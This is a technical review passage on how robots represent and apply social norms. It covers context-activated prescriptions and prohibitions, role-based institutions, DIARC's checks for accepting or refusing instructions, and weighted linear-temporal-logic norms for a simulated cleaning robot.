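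The lists from one experiment suggest that hardly any permissions carry over from one scene to another, but when people in the other experiment directly considered an action from a different scene, they usually found it acceptable. Walking and listening, for example, are allowed nearly everywhere, but few people think to mention them in a library. A robot therefore shouldn't treat an action as forbidden just because it is missing from the list for the current context.

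Sarathy and colleagues used these judgments to test an algorithm that learns belief intervals. Every norm starts at [0, 1], and each participant's set of answers counts as one observation. The new belief and plausibility are each a weighted average of the old value and the value that the observation supports. With weights of 0.9 for old knowledge and 0.1 for new, a "yes" moves the interval from [0, 1] to [0.1, 1], and a "no" after that moves it to [0.09, 0.9]. The test used 30 participants' judgments of six actions in the library and six on the jogging path, with four actions, including running, common to both. The intervals narrowed around the share of people who had said yes in each place, so the algorithm learned that running is fine on the path but not in the library. It learned from direct answers to questions about norms. A robot that learned by watching people would have more trouble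 with prohibitions, because a prohibited action never occurs when everyone obeys.

The 2021 paper by Malle and colleagues compares prescriptions with prohibitions. Its generation experiment analyzed 119 participants, and its recognition experiment has the same number of recruits, the same design and the same questions as the detection experiment of 2017, so it is probably a fuller analysis of the same data and not an independent confirmation. The main results were these:

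| | Prescriptions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| Norms typed per scene | 6.37 | 4.95 |
| Top-ten norms found in only one scene | 87.5% | 48.8% |
| Local actions accepted | 95% | 83% |
| Imported actions accepted | 51% | 68% |
| Time to accept a local action | 1,087 ms | 1,522 ms |
| Time to accept an imported action | 1,330 ms | 1,374 ms |

The response times are the most informative part. If the sight of a library has already activated "be quiet", people should confirm that they are supposed to be quiet there faster than they confirm a norm from elsewhere. With prescriptions, people were about a quarter of a second faster for local actions, as expected, but with prohibitions they were slower for the local ones. Malle and colleagues have no explanation for that reversal and suspect it is an accident, since an unfinished replication with new scenes found no difference in either direction.

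They conclude that a context activates its prescriptions immediately, while people retrieve a prohibition only when they consider the action it forbids. This would be efficient, because the things one must not do in any place are practically unlimited. A beach that forbids nudity needs an explicit norm because some beaches allow it, but people arriving at a beach don't need to recall the ban on murder, which applies on every beach.

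Negation takes longer to process, which explains about 100 milliseconds of the delay in answering "Are you not allowed to do this here?", but answers to the version with "forbidden" were still much slower than answers about prescriptions. Another possible explanation is that prohibitions are more general than prescriptions. Yelling is out of place in a library, a boardroom and a restaurant, so people who accept an imported ban on yelling may be right. Malle and colleagues reject this explanation because a statistical measure of how well people tell local from imported norms was much lower for prohibitions (0.50 against 1.44). But the measure counts every "yes" to an imported norm as a mistake, even where the norm applies. Better evidence against it is that people were slower and less willing to accept the local prohibitions, which generality doesn't explain.

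The scenes were all ordinary and fairly safe. The paper concedes that dangerous places may bring more prohibitions to mind, and a robot in a laboratory or an operating theater would work in such a place.

### Loading prescriptions and checking prohibitions

The experiments suggest a design in which a robot loads prescriptions when it enters a context and checks prohibitions when it considers an action. Suppose a robot enters the library to find a book for a visitor. At the door it loads the obligation to be quiet as a goal and turns down its loudspeaker. Its planner then generates a plan to go to the shelf, take the book and call out to the visitor. The robot checks whether the library forbids each step. Calling across the room counts as yelling, so the planner replaces it with a walk back to the visitor's desk. The robot never checks the bans on running, eating or washing hands, because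 no step involves those actions.

Malle, Bello and Scheutz recommend something close to this to avoid the computational explosion they warn of. They expect each context to have few enough prescriptions to manage, and expect these to be safe to pursue as long as the robot has activated the right ones. If a goal matches none of them, the robot can ask whether it should pursue it. Malle and colleagues (2020) give another reason for putting prescriptions first: people think of them immediately on entering a place and will expect the robot to follow them.

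The 2020 paper also describes a data structure, a cube whose three dimensions are contexts, actions and strength. Each cell records how strongly one action is linked to one context. When the robot enters a patient's room, it retrieves the slice for that room. Most actions have no entry in a given slice, and the robot treats them as irrelevant there. The cube would first be filled from training manuals, interviews and surveys like those above. People would then correct the robot in a text game or in virtual reality, for example by telling it "No, we aren't in the patient room" or by adding a norm it had missed. Malle and colleagues had not yet fully tested this model.

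The human shortcut may not fully transfer to machines. People don't need an explicit ban on murder at the beach because the idea doesn't occur to them. But a planner searches through whatever the robot can physically do, which may include driving through a circle of children at story time because that is the shortest route. Survey respondents wouldn't think to list a norm against this, so designers have to supply many prohibitions that people never need to put into words.

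A robot that checks prohibitions only when it considers a new action won't notice when a change of context makes an ongoing action prohibited. For example, if it is already reading a message aloud when it enters the library, it isn't considering a new action, so the check never runs. The simplest remedy is to recheck all ongoing actions whenever the context changes.

### Institutions: norms for roles

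The five library norms apply to any agent X in the building. A librarian, however, has duties that a reader doesn't have. Stevan Tomic, Federico Pecora and Alessandro Saffiotti, in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, therefore index norms by activity and role. An institution in their sense consists of roles, actions, artifacts (the objects involved) and norms. Each norm applies a qualifier, such as "must", "use" or "before", to triples of a role, an action and an artifact. Their trading institution includes these norms:

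- must(Buyer, Pay, PayForm)
- must(Seller, GiveGoods, Goods)
- use(Seller, GiveGoods, Goods)
- before((Buyer, Pay, PayForm), (Buyer, ReceiveGoods, Goods))

There must also be exactly one buyer and one seller. None of this refers to a particular shop, person or robot. A separate list, the grounding, links the general terms to particular people, objects and behaviors. In the worked example, Nao, a small humanoid robot, is the buyer and a woman named Sally is the seller. Cash is the form of payment and a battery is the goods. Paying and giving goods both correspond to the physical behavior *give*, and receiving corresponds to *take*, so the same arm movement counts as paying when Nao makes it and as delivering goods when Sally does. Tomic and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher John Searle, who held that one thing can count as another in a given context, as a piece of paper counts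 as money.

The robot then makes two checks. Before the trade starts, it tests whether every agent can carry out the duties of its role. The example lists what each agent can do with each object, and Nao can be a buyer because it can give cash. A robot without a gripper would fail this check.

The other check concerns the sequence of events. In one version, Nao gives Sally cash, Sally takes it, and Sally then gives Nao the battery. This satisfies every norm. In the other, Sally takes the cash and hands it straight back. The norm that the seller must give goods is still satisfied, because "must" is defined only by whether Sally performed *give*, regardless of the object. The norm with "use" is violated, since she gave cash and the goods are the battery. A matching norm for the buyer is also violated, because Nao received cash and not the battery. If the designer had left out both of these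 norms, the robot would have accepted a refund as a completed sale.

Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti used a game to demonstrate that norms can be reused. In the game, a runner visits letters marked on the floor, says a word for each and tries not to be caught. Two robots played it first. The designers then let a child take over as the runner by changing a single assignment, without changing the norms. The game shows that the method can control real robots, but not whether people found their behavior appropriate.

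Unlike the library norms, an institution's norms have no evidence or strengths, and because they are all constraints, the planner has no acceptable plan when they conflict. The robot must also know which institution it is in. Tomic and colleagues list this as a problem for future methods and give the example of two people with a ball, who might be playing football, basketball or tennis.

### Overlapping, misread and unfamiliar contexts

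All these designs work best when the robot is in exactly one context and knows which, but real places overlap. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle point out that a library contains a checkout desk, restrooms and conference rooms, each with somewhat different norms. A robot in one of the conference rooms is also in the library, so N1's condition is true and the robot is obliged to be quiet in a meeting where people expect it to speak. The format has no rule that gives the smaller context priority. In their simulation, they avoid this conflict by stipulating that an agent is in either the library or a boardroom, never both.

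Malle and colleagues (2020) deal with overlap by dividing contexts into variants. A robot that assists nurses may start with the norm "when in a patient's room, be quiet". Later it learns to answer when a patient there asks a question, and to announce itself when it brings medication. Each exception is a norm with a longer list of conditions. These norms are easy to write down, but the catalog grows quickly. Ten features, each present or absent, can define 1,024 variants of the same room, and somebody has to decide which variants need their own norms.

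Institutions can also overlap. A game played at school is still subject to the school's norms, but *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* leaves the relation between the two for later work. Its definition also allows each agent only one role. *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019), which uses the same kind of framework, allows an agent to have several roles and several institutions to share a setting. A child could then be both a pupil and a runner, but the robot would still need to know whether the pupil's duty not to run indoors outranks the runner's duty to get away.

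A robot may also misread its context, and this affects the norms it learns as well as the ones it follows. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle simulated two agents that learn permissions while moving from a library into a boardroom. One always knows where it is. The other is unsure near the doorway and credits what it observes there partly to both places. They ended up with these intervals:

| Permission | People who said yes | Reliable agent | Unsure agent |
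|---|---|---|---|
| Talk in the library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talk in the boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walk in the library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walk in the boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |

The reliable agent's intervals all contain the true figure, while the unsure agent's are narrower and all miss it. The unsure agent counted each doorway observation twice, once for each place, so it had more data about both places and became more confident in wrong conclusions, including that talking in the library is probably fine. The format allows a lower weight for a source when the context is doubtful, but in this run the doubtful observations still narrowed the intervals. A narrow interval is therefore good evidence about a norm only if the robot knew where it was when it learned the norm.

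The paper suggests that agents could discover such errors by comparing their intervals, and could count as agreeing when the intervals overlap or have nearby centers. Overlap would be a poor test here. The two intervals for talking in the library overlap from 0.57 to 0.64, so the agents would count as agreeing even though the centers are about 0.45 and 0.68.

The interval [0, 1] is more useful in an unfamiliar context. The reliable agent had no data on drinking in the library, so it kept [0, 1] for that permission, which marks it as something to ask about. The norm cube is less cautious. It treats an action without an entry as irrelevant, so the robot can't tell whether nobody minds drinking or it just hasn't been told. If the whole place is new, the robot has no frame or slice to load. With the single-feature model, it could still apply some norms, since a speaker at a lectern activates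 the same norm in a building the robot has never entered.

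## How the DIARC architecture checks an instruction against norms

DIARC (Distributed Integrated Affect, Reflection and Cognition) is working software that tests each action against a set of prohibitions before the robot acts. It implements part of the proposal in which a robot would load a library's prescriptions on entering and check prohibitions at each step. *An Overview of the Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection DIARC Architecture*, by Scheutz, Williams and colleagues, presents DIARC as a scheme from which designers assemble the architecture for a particular robot. Speech recognition, vision, goal management and other components run in parallel, each at its own speed and with its own memory. A component can store knowledge in any form, but all messages between components are logical expressions, so the robot can use a sonar reading as the reason when it refuses an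 instruction aloud.

### From a sentence to an action

Suppose a small humanoid robot is standing on a table and a person tells it to walk forward. The speech recognizer converts the sound into text. The parser looks up each word's grammatical role and its part of a logical formula in a dictionary, then assembles the formula. Other components work out which objects the speaker means and what the speaker intends, which may differ from the literal meaning of the words. The result is want(commX, movedOneMeter(self)), where commX is the speaker. If the robot accepts the request, the Goal Manager receives movedOneMeter(self) as a goal.

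The Goal Manager sets the goal's priority and starts an Action Interpreter, which finds a suitable action and handles it in four steps:

1. It verifies that the action is not forbidden and would not put the robot into a forbidden state.
2. It checks the pre-conditions, which must hold before the action starts. To pick up a cup, for example, the robot needs a free hand.
3. It monitors the operating conditions while the action runs, and cancels the action if one of them fails.
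4. It checks the post-conditions afterwards. A robot that has picked up a cup should find the cup in its hand and off the table.

If the action is a script of smaller actions, the interpreter repeats a similar process for each one. It checks conditions with observers, which are small perceptual actions, or with a stored record of the world's state where no observer exists.

DIARC checks whether an action is forbidden before the action starts, but while the action is running it monitors only the operating conditions. It can therefore miss a ban that takes effect during the action, unless a designer has written that ban into the operating conditions.

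Several components hold the knowledge that these steps use:

| Component | Contents | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Meanings of words | Dictionary entries that pair grammar with logic |
| Belief component | Facts, social roles, rules about duty and harm | Logical statements and if-then rules |
| Goal Manager | Forbidden actions and states | A list |
| Action Database | Actions and scripts | Names and arguments, with the three kinds of condition |
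| Affordance component | How to use and handle objects in a given context | If-then rules with belief intervals |

DIARC thus stores norms in several places. To find everything the robot must not do, a designer would have to search the belief component, the Goal Manager's list, the affordance rules and the pre-conditions of individual actions.

People can add to these stores by talking to the robot. In Scheutz and colleagues' main example, a person tells a robot to pick up a knife by the handle, but the word "handle" is new to the robot. It labels the word UT1, fails to find a UT1 in the camera image, and asks what a handle is. The person answers that it is the orange part of the knife. The belief component stores this as looksLike(UT1, partOf(orange, knife)) and notifies the vision component, and the robot can then carry out the original instruction.

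The robot can learn a norm in the same way, from a single sentence. "Hold a knife by the handle when you use it" becomes a rule whose left side contains the knife's features and the context of use, and whose right side contains the correct grip. The robot can apply the rule immediately. In the recorded dialogue, however, the robot learns a word rather than a norm, and the dialogue doesn't establish which speakers the robot should believe.

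### Conditions for accepting an instruction

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that an instruction should meet before a robot accepts it. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, add examples of robots that neglect some of them, and Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022), in *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, demonstrate robots that refuse on several of these grounds. One failure of each condition might look like this:

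| Condition | Question | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does the robot know how to do it? | A person asks for a squat, and the robot has no script for one |
| Capacity | Is the robot physically able to do it? | The person teaches it the steps of a squat, but it has a wheeled base and no legs |
| Priority and timing | Can the robot do it right now? | The robot is busy with a more urgent task |
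| Social role | Does the robot's role oblige it to do this? | A stranger in the street tells the robot to follow |
| Permissibility | Would it violate a norm? | The robot is holding a knife in the air, and the person in front of it says to let go |

In the squat demonstration, the robot learned the script but then refused to perform it, saying that it did not know how to crouch down. In fact it was physically unable to crouch, and it would have said so if its knowledge base had contained that fact. The accuracy of an explanation therefore depends on what someone has told the robot about itself.

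Briggs and colleagues concentrate on the last two conditions, which are more controversial grounds for refusing an instruction than being unable to carry it out. Besides the stranger in the street, they describe a care-home robot that follows one resident to a bedroom when its duty is to stay in the common area. Another robot, asked by a building contractor for one more plank, tears a board off the neighbor's fence. The contractor has the right to give the robot orders, but that right doesn't cover the neighbor's property.

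*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) points out that the list is a chain of tests for adopting a goal, not a list of grounds for refusing one. The difference matters when someone without authority over the robot makes a good suggestion. Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams give the example of a stranger in a supermarket who tells a robot to take another aisle because the current one is blocked. The robot has no duty to obey, but it should probably change course.

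The 2022 system checks the speaker's authority first, then the robot's capability, its obligation, and whether the action conforms to norms. The order affects which reason the robot gives for refusing. If a stranger asks for a squat and the robot has no script for one, the robot with the 2015 system says it doesn't know how, because that system checks for a script first. With the 2022 system, it would say that the stranger lacks the authority to ask.

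### The rules behind a refusal

The last two conditions meet in one rule of Briggs and Scheutz:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Agent α adopts φ as a goal if it has an obligation to achieve φ and no permission to leave φ undone. In standard deontic logic the two halves would mean the same thing, but in DIARC they are separate predicates with separate rules. Obligations come from social roles: a superior's wish obliges the robot, except for certain goals that only an administrator may set. Permission to refuse comes from a norm about safety:

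unsafe(φ) ⇒ ∀α per(α, ¬φ)

A goal is unsafe if it could harm any agent, including the robot. Under another rule, if there is no support ahead, as at the edge of the table, moving one meter could harm the robot unless an exception exists. The norm permits the robot to decline an unsafe goal rather than forbidding it to walk off the table. Because the robot may decline, the main rule keeps it from adopting the goal.

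Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated this with a Nao robot. When the person first says "Walk forward", the robot has no belief about the edge, so the goal passes the norm check. The walking script then switches on the sonar, detects nothing ahead and fails, and the robot explains that there is no support in front of it. After the failure, the belief component contains the fact ahead(noSupport), so when the person repeats the order, the rules classify the goal as unsafe and the robot objects without trying to walk. The robot walks after the person says "I will catch you" and gives the order again.

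The same order failed first for a practical reason and then because of a norm. The robot obeys unless it can prove it has a reason to refuse, so the norm check won't stop it if its sensors miss a danger or no rule covers that danger.

The final step is the least clear. The harm rule allows for exceptions, but the paper doesn't explain how "I will catch you" becomes one, or why the sonar test doesn't stop the robot again. The robot also believes the person's promise without question. By contrast, a robot that Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams demonstrated refuses to walk backward because it has no rear sensors. When the person says that the area behind it is safe, it replies that it can't know this because it doesn't trust the speaker. The same test of trust would be useful for newly taught norms, since without it anyone the robot can hear could change its rules.

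The robot's explanations also improved. In 2015, programmers had to write by hand the function that looked up reasons. The later robot takes its reasons from the rule that blocked the action, and an advantage of using explicit norms this way is that the reason it gives is the actual reason it refused. For example, when a person asks for a mug, the robot combines belongsTo(mug, ravenna) with a rule that using someone's property without permission is improper. It then says that it should not hand over the mug because it belongs to Ravenna, who hasn't given permission.

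The evidence for all of this comes from demonstrations, which Briggs and Scheutz call proofs of concept. The evidence on how people react to a robot that refuses is better. In experiments that Briggs and colleagues summarize, a Nao robot protested when participants told it to knock down a particular tower of soda cans. Roughly a third to a half of the participants ended the task before the robot had used up its limited number of refusals. But a hidden human operator controlled the robot, so the experiments don't test DIARC's reasoning. Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams concede that their methods are "very limited". A robot would need to consider long-term effects and risks to bystanders, but the person giving the order usually wants it carried out at once.

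### Fetching a kitchen knife

Some norms govern how an action is done, which a list of forbidden actions can't express well. For example, a robot may carry a knife to a cook but shouldn't walk up silently behind the cook with it. *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) proposes two additions to DIARC for such cases. It works through an example in which a person asks a kitchen robot, "Can you bring me something to cut a tomato?"

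The Goal Manager divides the task into finding an object, picking it up and bringing it. To find one, the robot uses affordance rules, an affordance being something that an object allows an agent to do. One rule, with the belief interval [0.8, 1], is

hasSharpEdge(O) ∧ domain(X, kitchen) ⇒ cutWith(X, O)

The camera gives 0.95 support to the statement that the knife has a sharp edge, and the robot is certain that it is in a kitchen, which counts as 1.0. The "and" multiplies these two numbers, and applying the rule multiplies the result by the rule's own support:

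0.95 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.76

The conclusion that the knife will cut has the interval [0.76, 1]. According to the overview of DIARC, the robot relies on such a conclusion only if a confidence score computed from the interval exceeds a threshold, which may depend on context.

Social rules have the same form as this rule about what knives can do. When handing over a knife, the robot should hold it by the blade and turn the handle toward the other person. It may hold the handle if the blade is dirty or in use. In the example the blade is dirty, so the robot takes the handle.

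For the last part of the task, the robot doesn't look up a rule at all. It compares its plan with stored scenarios, using a program that measures how far two situations share the same structure:

| Stored scenario | Similarity to the plan | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone surprises a person from behind and hits them with a baseball bat | 0.4465 | No |
| Someone surprises a person from behind with flowers | 0.4285 | Yes |
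| Someone carrying a hot saucepan warns people while passing behind them | 0.2910 | Yes |

The plan most closely matches the attack scenario, so the robot modifies the plan and compares it again. Once the plan includes a warning before the approach, the saucepan scenario becomes the closest match and the robot can go ahead. If no modification produced an acceptable match, the procedure would return an error.

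The robot behaves well here without a norm requiring it to give warning when it carries something sharp. That could be useful in situations nobody has written a rule for. But the decision depends on a gap of 0.018 between the bat and the flowers, and the algorithm considers only the closest match. A slightly different description of either scene could put the flowers first, and the robot would then approach with the knife without warning. The decision is also harder to justify to the cook than one based on a rule. The example comes from a position paper with three invented scenarios, which shows how such a mechanism could work but not how often it would choose correctly.

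### A norm that depends on the room

*An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures* (Jackson, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes two weaknesses of DIARC's earlier norm check. The Goal Manager's list applied everywhere, so a robot that must not take pictures in a washroom could not take them in a corridor either. The check also covered only the immediate action, so it could approve a harmless first step that could commit the robot to a forbidden one later.

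The robot deals with the first problem by recognizing places. A laser scanner produces a three-dimensional cloud of points around it, and a trained program matches the cloud to a known place and outputs a label. The Goal Manager passes the label to a planner as a fact such as in(corridor).

For the second problem they use a planner that considers the whole sequence of actions. Their norms, like those for the library, link a context C to an obligation, prohibition or permission, here over a set x of actions or states. The planner turns obligations and prohibitions into constraints on every step k of the plan:

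- Forbidden: ∀k ¬(C_k ∧ x_k), so that x never holds while the robot is in the context.
- Obligated: ∀k ¬(C_k ∧ ¬x_k), so that x always holds while the robot is in the context.

A solver then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal and satisfies all the constraints. If none exists, it returns an unsatisfiable core, a minimal set of goals, norms and action conditions that cannot all be satisfied.

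In the test scenario, a person tells a wheeled robot to report who is in the room. The robot must first make a noise to get people's attention, then take a picture, and then report the occupants. The only norm is that it must not take pictures in the washroom. In the corridor, the laboratory and the study room, the planner returned the three actions in order. It returned no plan in the washroom, and the unsatisfiable core showed the conflict between taking a picture and being in the washroom. A robot that checked one action at a time could have made the noise before objecting to the picture.

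The test shows that the components exchange the right information and that the planner detects this conflict. The test was limited, partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Jackson and colleagues replayed scans they had recorded earlier, and the robot did not carry out the plans. It also did not voice a refusal, because they left the step of turning the core into a sentence for later. The test used only one norm, so norms could not conflict with each other, and nobody measured how often the system would mistake a washroom for another room. The planner receives a label without any measure of confidence, so after such a mistake it would approve taking the picture.

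The encoding also has limits that this scenario doesn't expose. The constraint for obligations works for a lasting state such as being quiet, but an obligation to greet people on entering would fail at the first step, before the robot could speak. The washroom norm uses the fact did-takepicture, which the planner sets when the robot takes a picture. If nothing resets that fact, the planner will also reject a plan to take a picture in the corridor and then enter the washroom. Permissions produce no constraint, so they can't make exceptions to prohibitions.

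### Agents that rank their plans by norms

Another way to build norms into an architecture starts from belief-desire-intention agents. Such an agent has beliefs about the world, desires that it might pursue, and intentions, which are the plans it has committed itself to. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, give each norm an activation condition and an expiry condition. Their example is a software assistant for emergency workers during a flood, with two norms:

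- It is forbidden to evacuate people to area Y. The norm becomes active when Y is unsafe and expires when Y is safe.
- It is obligatory to send emergency services to area X from an area numbered between X + 1 and X + 3. The norm becomes active when X is at high risk and empty of people, and expires when X is secured.

Whenever the agent's beliefs change, it creates a specific copy of a norm for each area that meets the activation condition, and deletes copies that have expired. It then compares its possible plans with only the active copies.

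Suppose that area 1 floods and areas 2 to 5 are not at high risk. The plan is to isolate area 1, evacuate people to area Y and send help from area Z, where Z must be greater than Y. Isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, which activates the ban on evacuating people there. Help may come only from areas 2 to 4, so only Y = 3 and Z = 4 satisfy both norms. In the paper's sample data, however, the only emergency worker is in area 3, so this plan sends nobody. It still obeys every norm because the obligation covers the action of sending help, not its arrival.

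An agent of this kind may break a norm if it cannot reach its goal otherwise, and it chooses plans that violate as little as necessary. DIARC instead refuses and explains why. Each response suits its setting. A person who hears a refusal can correct a misunderstanding or offer to catch the robot, but an agent working alone has to decide for itself what to do. The flood agent also assumes that its actions always succeed, whereas DIARC checks post-conditions because a physical robot's actions can fail.

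*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews several related designs. One of them, EMIL-A, can recognize new norms and turn them into goals, and it gives more weight to more salient norms. *SONAR* brings the approach to social robots by combining belief-desire-intention reasoning with large language models and fuzzy logic, which allows statements to be partly true. Its developers tried it in experiments with people.

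### DIARC and language models

Recent work connects DIARC to trained models, whose outputs are harder to compare with a norm. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) connects DIARC to OpenVLA, a model that takes camera images and an instruction and produces robot movements as sets of seven numbers. These numbers don't identify objects, so DIARC can't check a rule about knives against them directly. The system therefore reads symbolic states from the model's hidden layers and puts them in DIARC's belief store while the model controls a simulated robot. A test for forbidden states could in principle use these symbols if they are accurate.

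Scheutz and Krause (2026), in *Bridging Cognitive Robotics and Generative AI Protocols*, let AI agents use DIARC's actions as tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for language models to call outside software. If these calls go through the Action Interpreter, it will check an agent's request for forbidden actions just as it checks a person's. The rules about social roles would need an addition to cover AI agents, because an agent may be acting for a supervisor, a stranger or nobody in particular.

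Norms can also help a robot understand an instruction. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of whether language models can use norms to work out which object a speaker means. DIARC usually settles on the object before checking the norms, which can go wrong in such cases. If Ravenna's mug and a spare one are both on the table, a robot told to hand over "the mug" might select Ravenna's and then refuse, although the norm about property suggests that the speaker meant the spare.

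## A cleaning robot with weighted norms in temporal logic

The simulated vacuum-cleaning robot of Kasenberg and Scheutz can suspend any norm by incurring a penalty, so it always has a plan. The planner that kept DIARC from taking pictures in a washroom, by contrast, returns no plan when a norm blocks the goal. The cleaning robot's weighted norms are formulas in linear temporal logic, which describes how events should unfold over time.

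### Norms about time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds a few operators to the ordinary logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". Time is an endless sequence of steps, and at each step every basic statement, such as "the robot is docked", is either true or false. The operators are:

- X φ: φ is true at the next step.
- G φ: φ is true now and at every later step ("always").
- ◇ φ: φ is true now or at some later step ("eventually").
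- φ U ψ: φ stays true until ψ becomes true, and ψ does become true at some point.

Many papers write "eventually" as F, which is easy to confuse with the F of prohibition.

These operators can express the order of events, which the library norms could not. *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2013) describes a search-and-rescue robot that must tell the other searchers it has surveyed a room before it goes to another. The paper defines "φ before ψ" as ¬(¬φ U ψ), which means ψ cannot happen unless φ has already happened. Its method blocks forbidden actions and triggers required ones, but does not address which norm to violate when the robot can't comply with all of them.

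Kasenberg and Scheutz use weights for that purpose. Their robot has four norms:

| Norm | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | G roomsClean | 1 |
| Avoid damage to itself | G ¬robotDamaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or let them come to harm | ∀x G(human(x) → ¬injured(x)) | 40,000 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | ∀h G(human(h) → (¬talk(r) U ¬talking(h))) | 5 |

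Here r is the robot. LTL has no "for all", so ∀ is shorthand for one copy of the formula per person. The paper's formula for injuries lacks the outer brackets, so on a strict reading it would protect people only at the first step. In the formula about interrupting, U requires its second part to happen eventually, so a robot that waited silently beside someone who never stopped talking would still violate the norm. A weaker "until" without that requirement would fix this.

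None of the formulas contains an operator for obligation, prohibition or permission. Kasenberg and Scheutz treat every formula as obligatory and write a prohibition as "always not". They write each norm's context into its formula, as with "while they are speaking" here, so the robot has no separate step for activating norms and tracks all of them all the time.

### From a formula to a plan

The robot plans with a Markov decision process, a model of a world in which actions have uncertain results. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. In the cleaning example, a state includes the positions of the robot and the person, the battery level, the robot's health and the messes on the floor. Each state is also labeled with the basic statements that are true in it. The planner produces a policy, which determines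 the robot's action in every situation.

The probabilities in such a model depend only on the present state, but a norm may depend on the past. The search-and-rescue robot, for instance, may leave a room only if it has already sent its message. An automaton provides the missing memory. It has a finite number of states of its own and moves between them according to which statements are true at each step. For the norm against damage, two states are enough:

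1. The automaton starts in "intact" and stays there as long as robotDamaged is false.
2. It moves to "broken" at the first step where robotDamaged is true.
3. It never leaves "broken".

Time has no end in LTL, so there is no last step at which to check the result. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore use Rabin automata, which have one or more pairs of state sets, each pair consisting of a set called Fin and a set called Inf. The automaton accepts a sequence of events if, for at least one pair, it visits the states in Fin only finitely often and visits Inf infinitely often. For the damage norm, Fin contains "broken" and Inf contains "intact".

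The planner then combines the automaton with the Markov decision process. Each combined state is a pair (s, q), where s is a world state and q is an automaton state. If an action leads from s to s′ with some probability, it leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the same probability, where q′ is the automaton's state after processing the label of s′. The planner searches this combined model for regions where the robot can stay forever while keeping the automaton's run acceptable. The highest probability of obeying the norm equals the highest probability of reaching such a region.

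The method fails for the cleaning norm. The person will eventually make a mess, so the probability that the rooms are always clean is zero whatever the robot does. By this measure, all policies are then equally good, including one that never cleans.

### Paying to suspend a norm

Kasenberg and Scheutz solve this by letting the robot either keep or suspend each norm at each step. If it keeps the norm, the automaton processes the step as usual and there is no penalty. If it suspends the norm, the automaton skips the step and stays in its present state, and the robot receives a penalty equal to the norm's weight. When the robot suffers damage, for example, suspending the damage norm for that step leaves the automaton in "intact" and adds a penalty of 200. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, explains that the penalty depends on the smallest set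 of time steps one would have to delete for the rest of the robot's history to satisfy the norm.

The total violation cost is

Σ γᵗ wₜ, summed over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

where wₜ is the combined weight of the norms suspended at step t. The discount factor γ, here 0.99, makes later violations count for less. A violation 100 steps from now counts for about 37% of its weight.

The planner finds the policy with the lowest expected cost by value iteration, which starts with a guess at each state's expected cost and repeatedly corrects it using the costs of the states that can follow. The planner does this once, before the robot moves, and needs all the probabilities in advance. While acting, the robot reconsiders which past steps to treat as suspended, based on what has happened since.

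The weights therefore determine how the robot trades one violation against another. Ignoring discounting, one step of damage is as bad as 200 steps with a dirty room, and one step of injury is as bad as 200 steps of damage. Conflicting formulas don't cause normative explosion, because the robot adds up weighted violations and never derives one obligation from another.

### Four scenarios

The simulated home has two rooms. The robot starts in Room 1 and a person starts in Room 2. At each step the person changes rooms with probability 0.125 and, in the first three scenarios, makes a mess with probability 0.2.

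With only the cleaning norm, the robot vacuums for as long as its battery allows and then docks. It suspends the norm while it recharges because a flat battery would force it to suspend the norm permanently.

Kasenberg and Scheutz then add the damage norm and a puddle in Room 1. The puddle would damage the robot if it tried to vacuum it, but evaporates in three steps. Waiting costs

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.9701

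while a single step of damage costs 200. The robot waits, and cleans up any new messes in Room 2 in the meantime.

Broken glass is more serious, because it doesn't evaporate and it injures the person whenever they enter the room. In this scenario the robot also has the norm against injury but can't give a warning. Leaving the glass for just one step costs at least

1 × 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001

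and vacuuming it costs 200, so the robot accepts the damage.

In the last scenario there is glass again, the person is on the phone, and the robot is able to warn them. It needs one step to reach the person, who will still be on the phone with probability 0.8. If the robot gives the warning and then leaves the glass where it is, the expected cost is

5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 3.96 + 100 = 103.96

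This is less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the call. The paper doesn't compare interrupting with waiting beside the person until the call ends. People in this scenario stay in their room while on the phone, so waiting might have had a lower total, unless the person could hang up and leave before the robot could speak.

Kasenberg and Scheutz present these tests as a proof of concept. Since they chose both the weights and the scenarios, the tests show that the planner makes the trade-offs the weights specify, but not that people would approve of them.

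### What discounting does

Nearly all of the 103.96 is the cost of leaving glass on the floor forever. Without discounting, that cost would be infinite. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, half the cost of one step of damage. A robot with these weights will never vacuum a mess that damages it unless a person is at risk. Delay doesn't change this. If the robot vacuums after t steps, the dirt up to then costs 100 × (1 − 0.99ᵗ) and the damage costs 200 × 0.99ᵗ. The total is 100 + 100 × 0.99ᵗ, which is always more than the 100 for never vacuuming.

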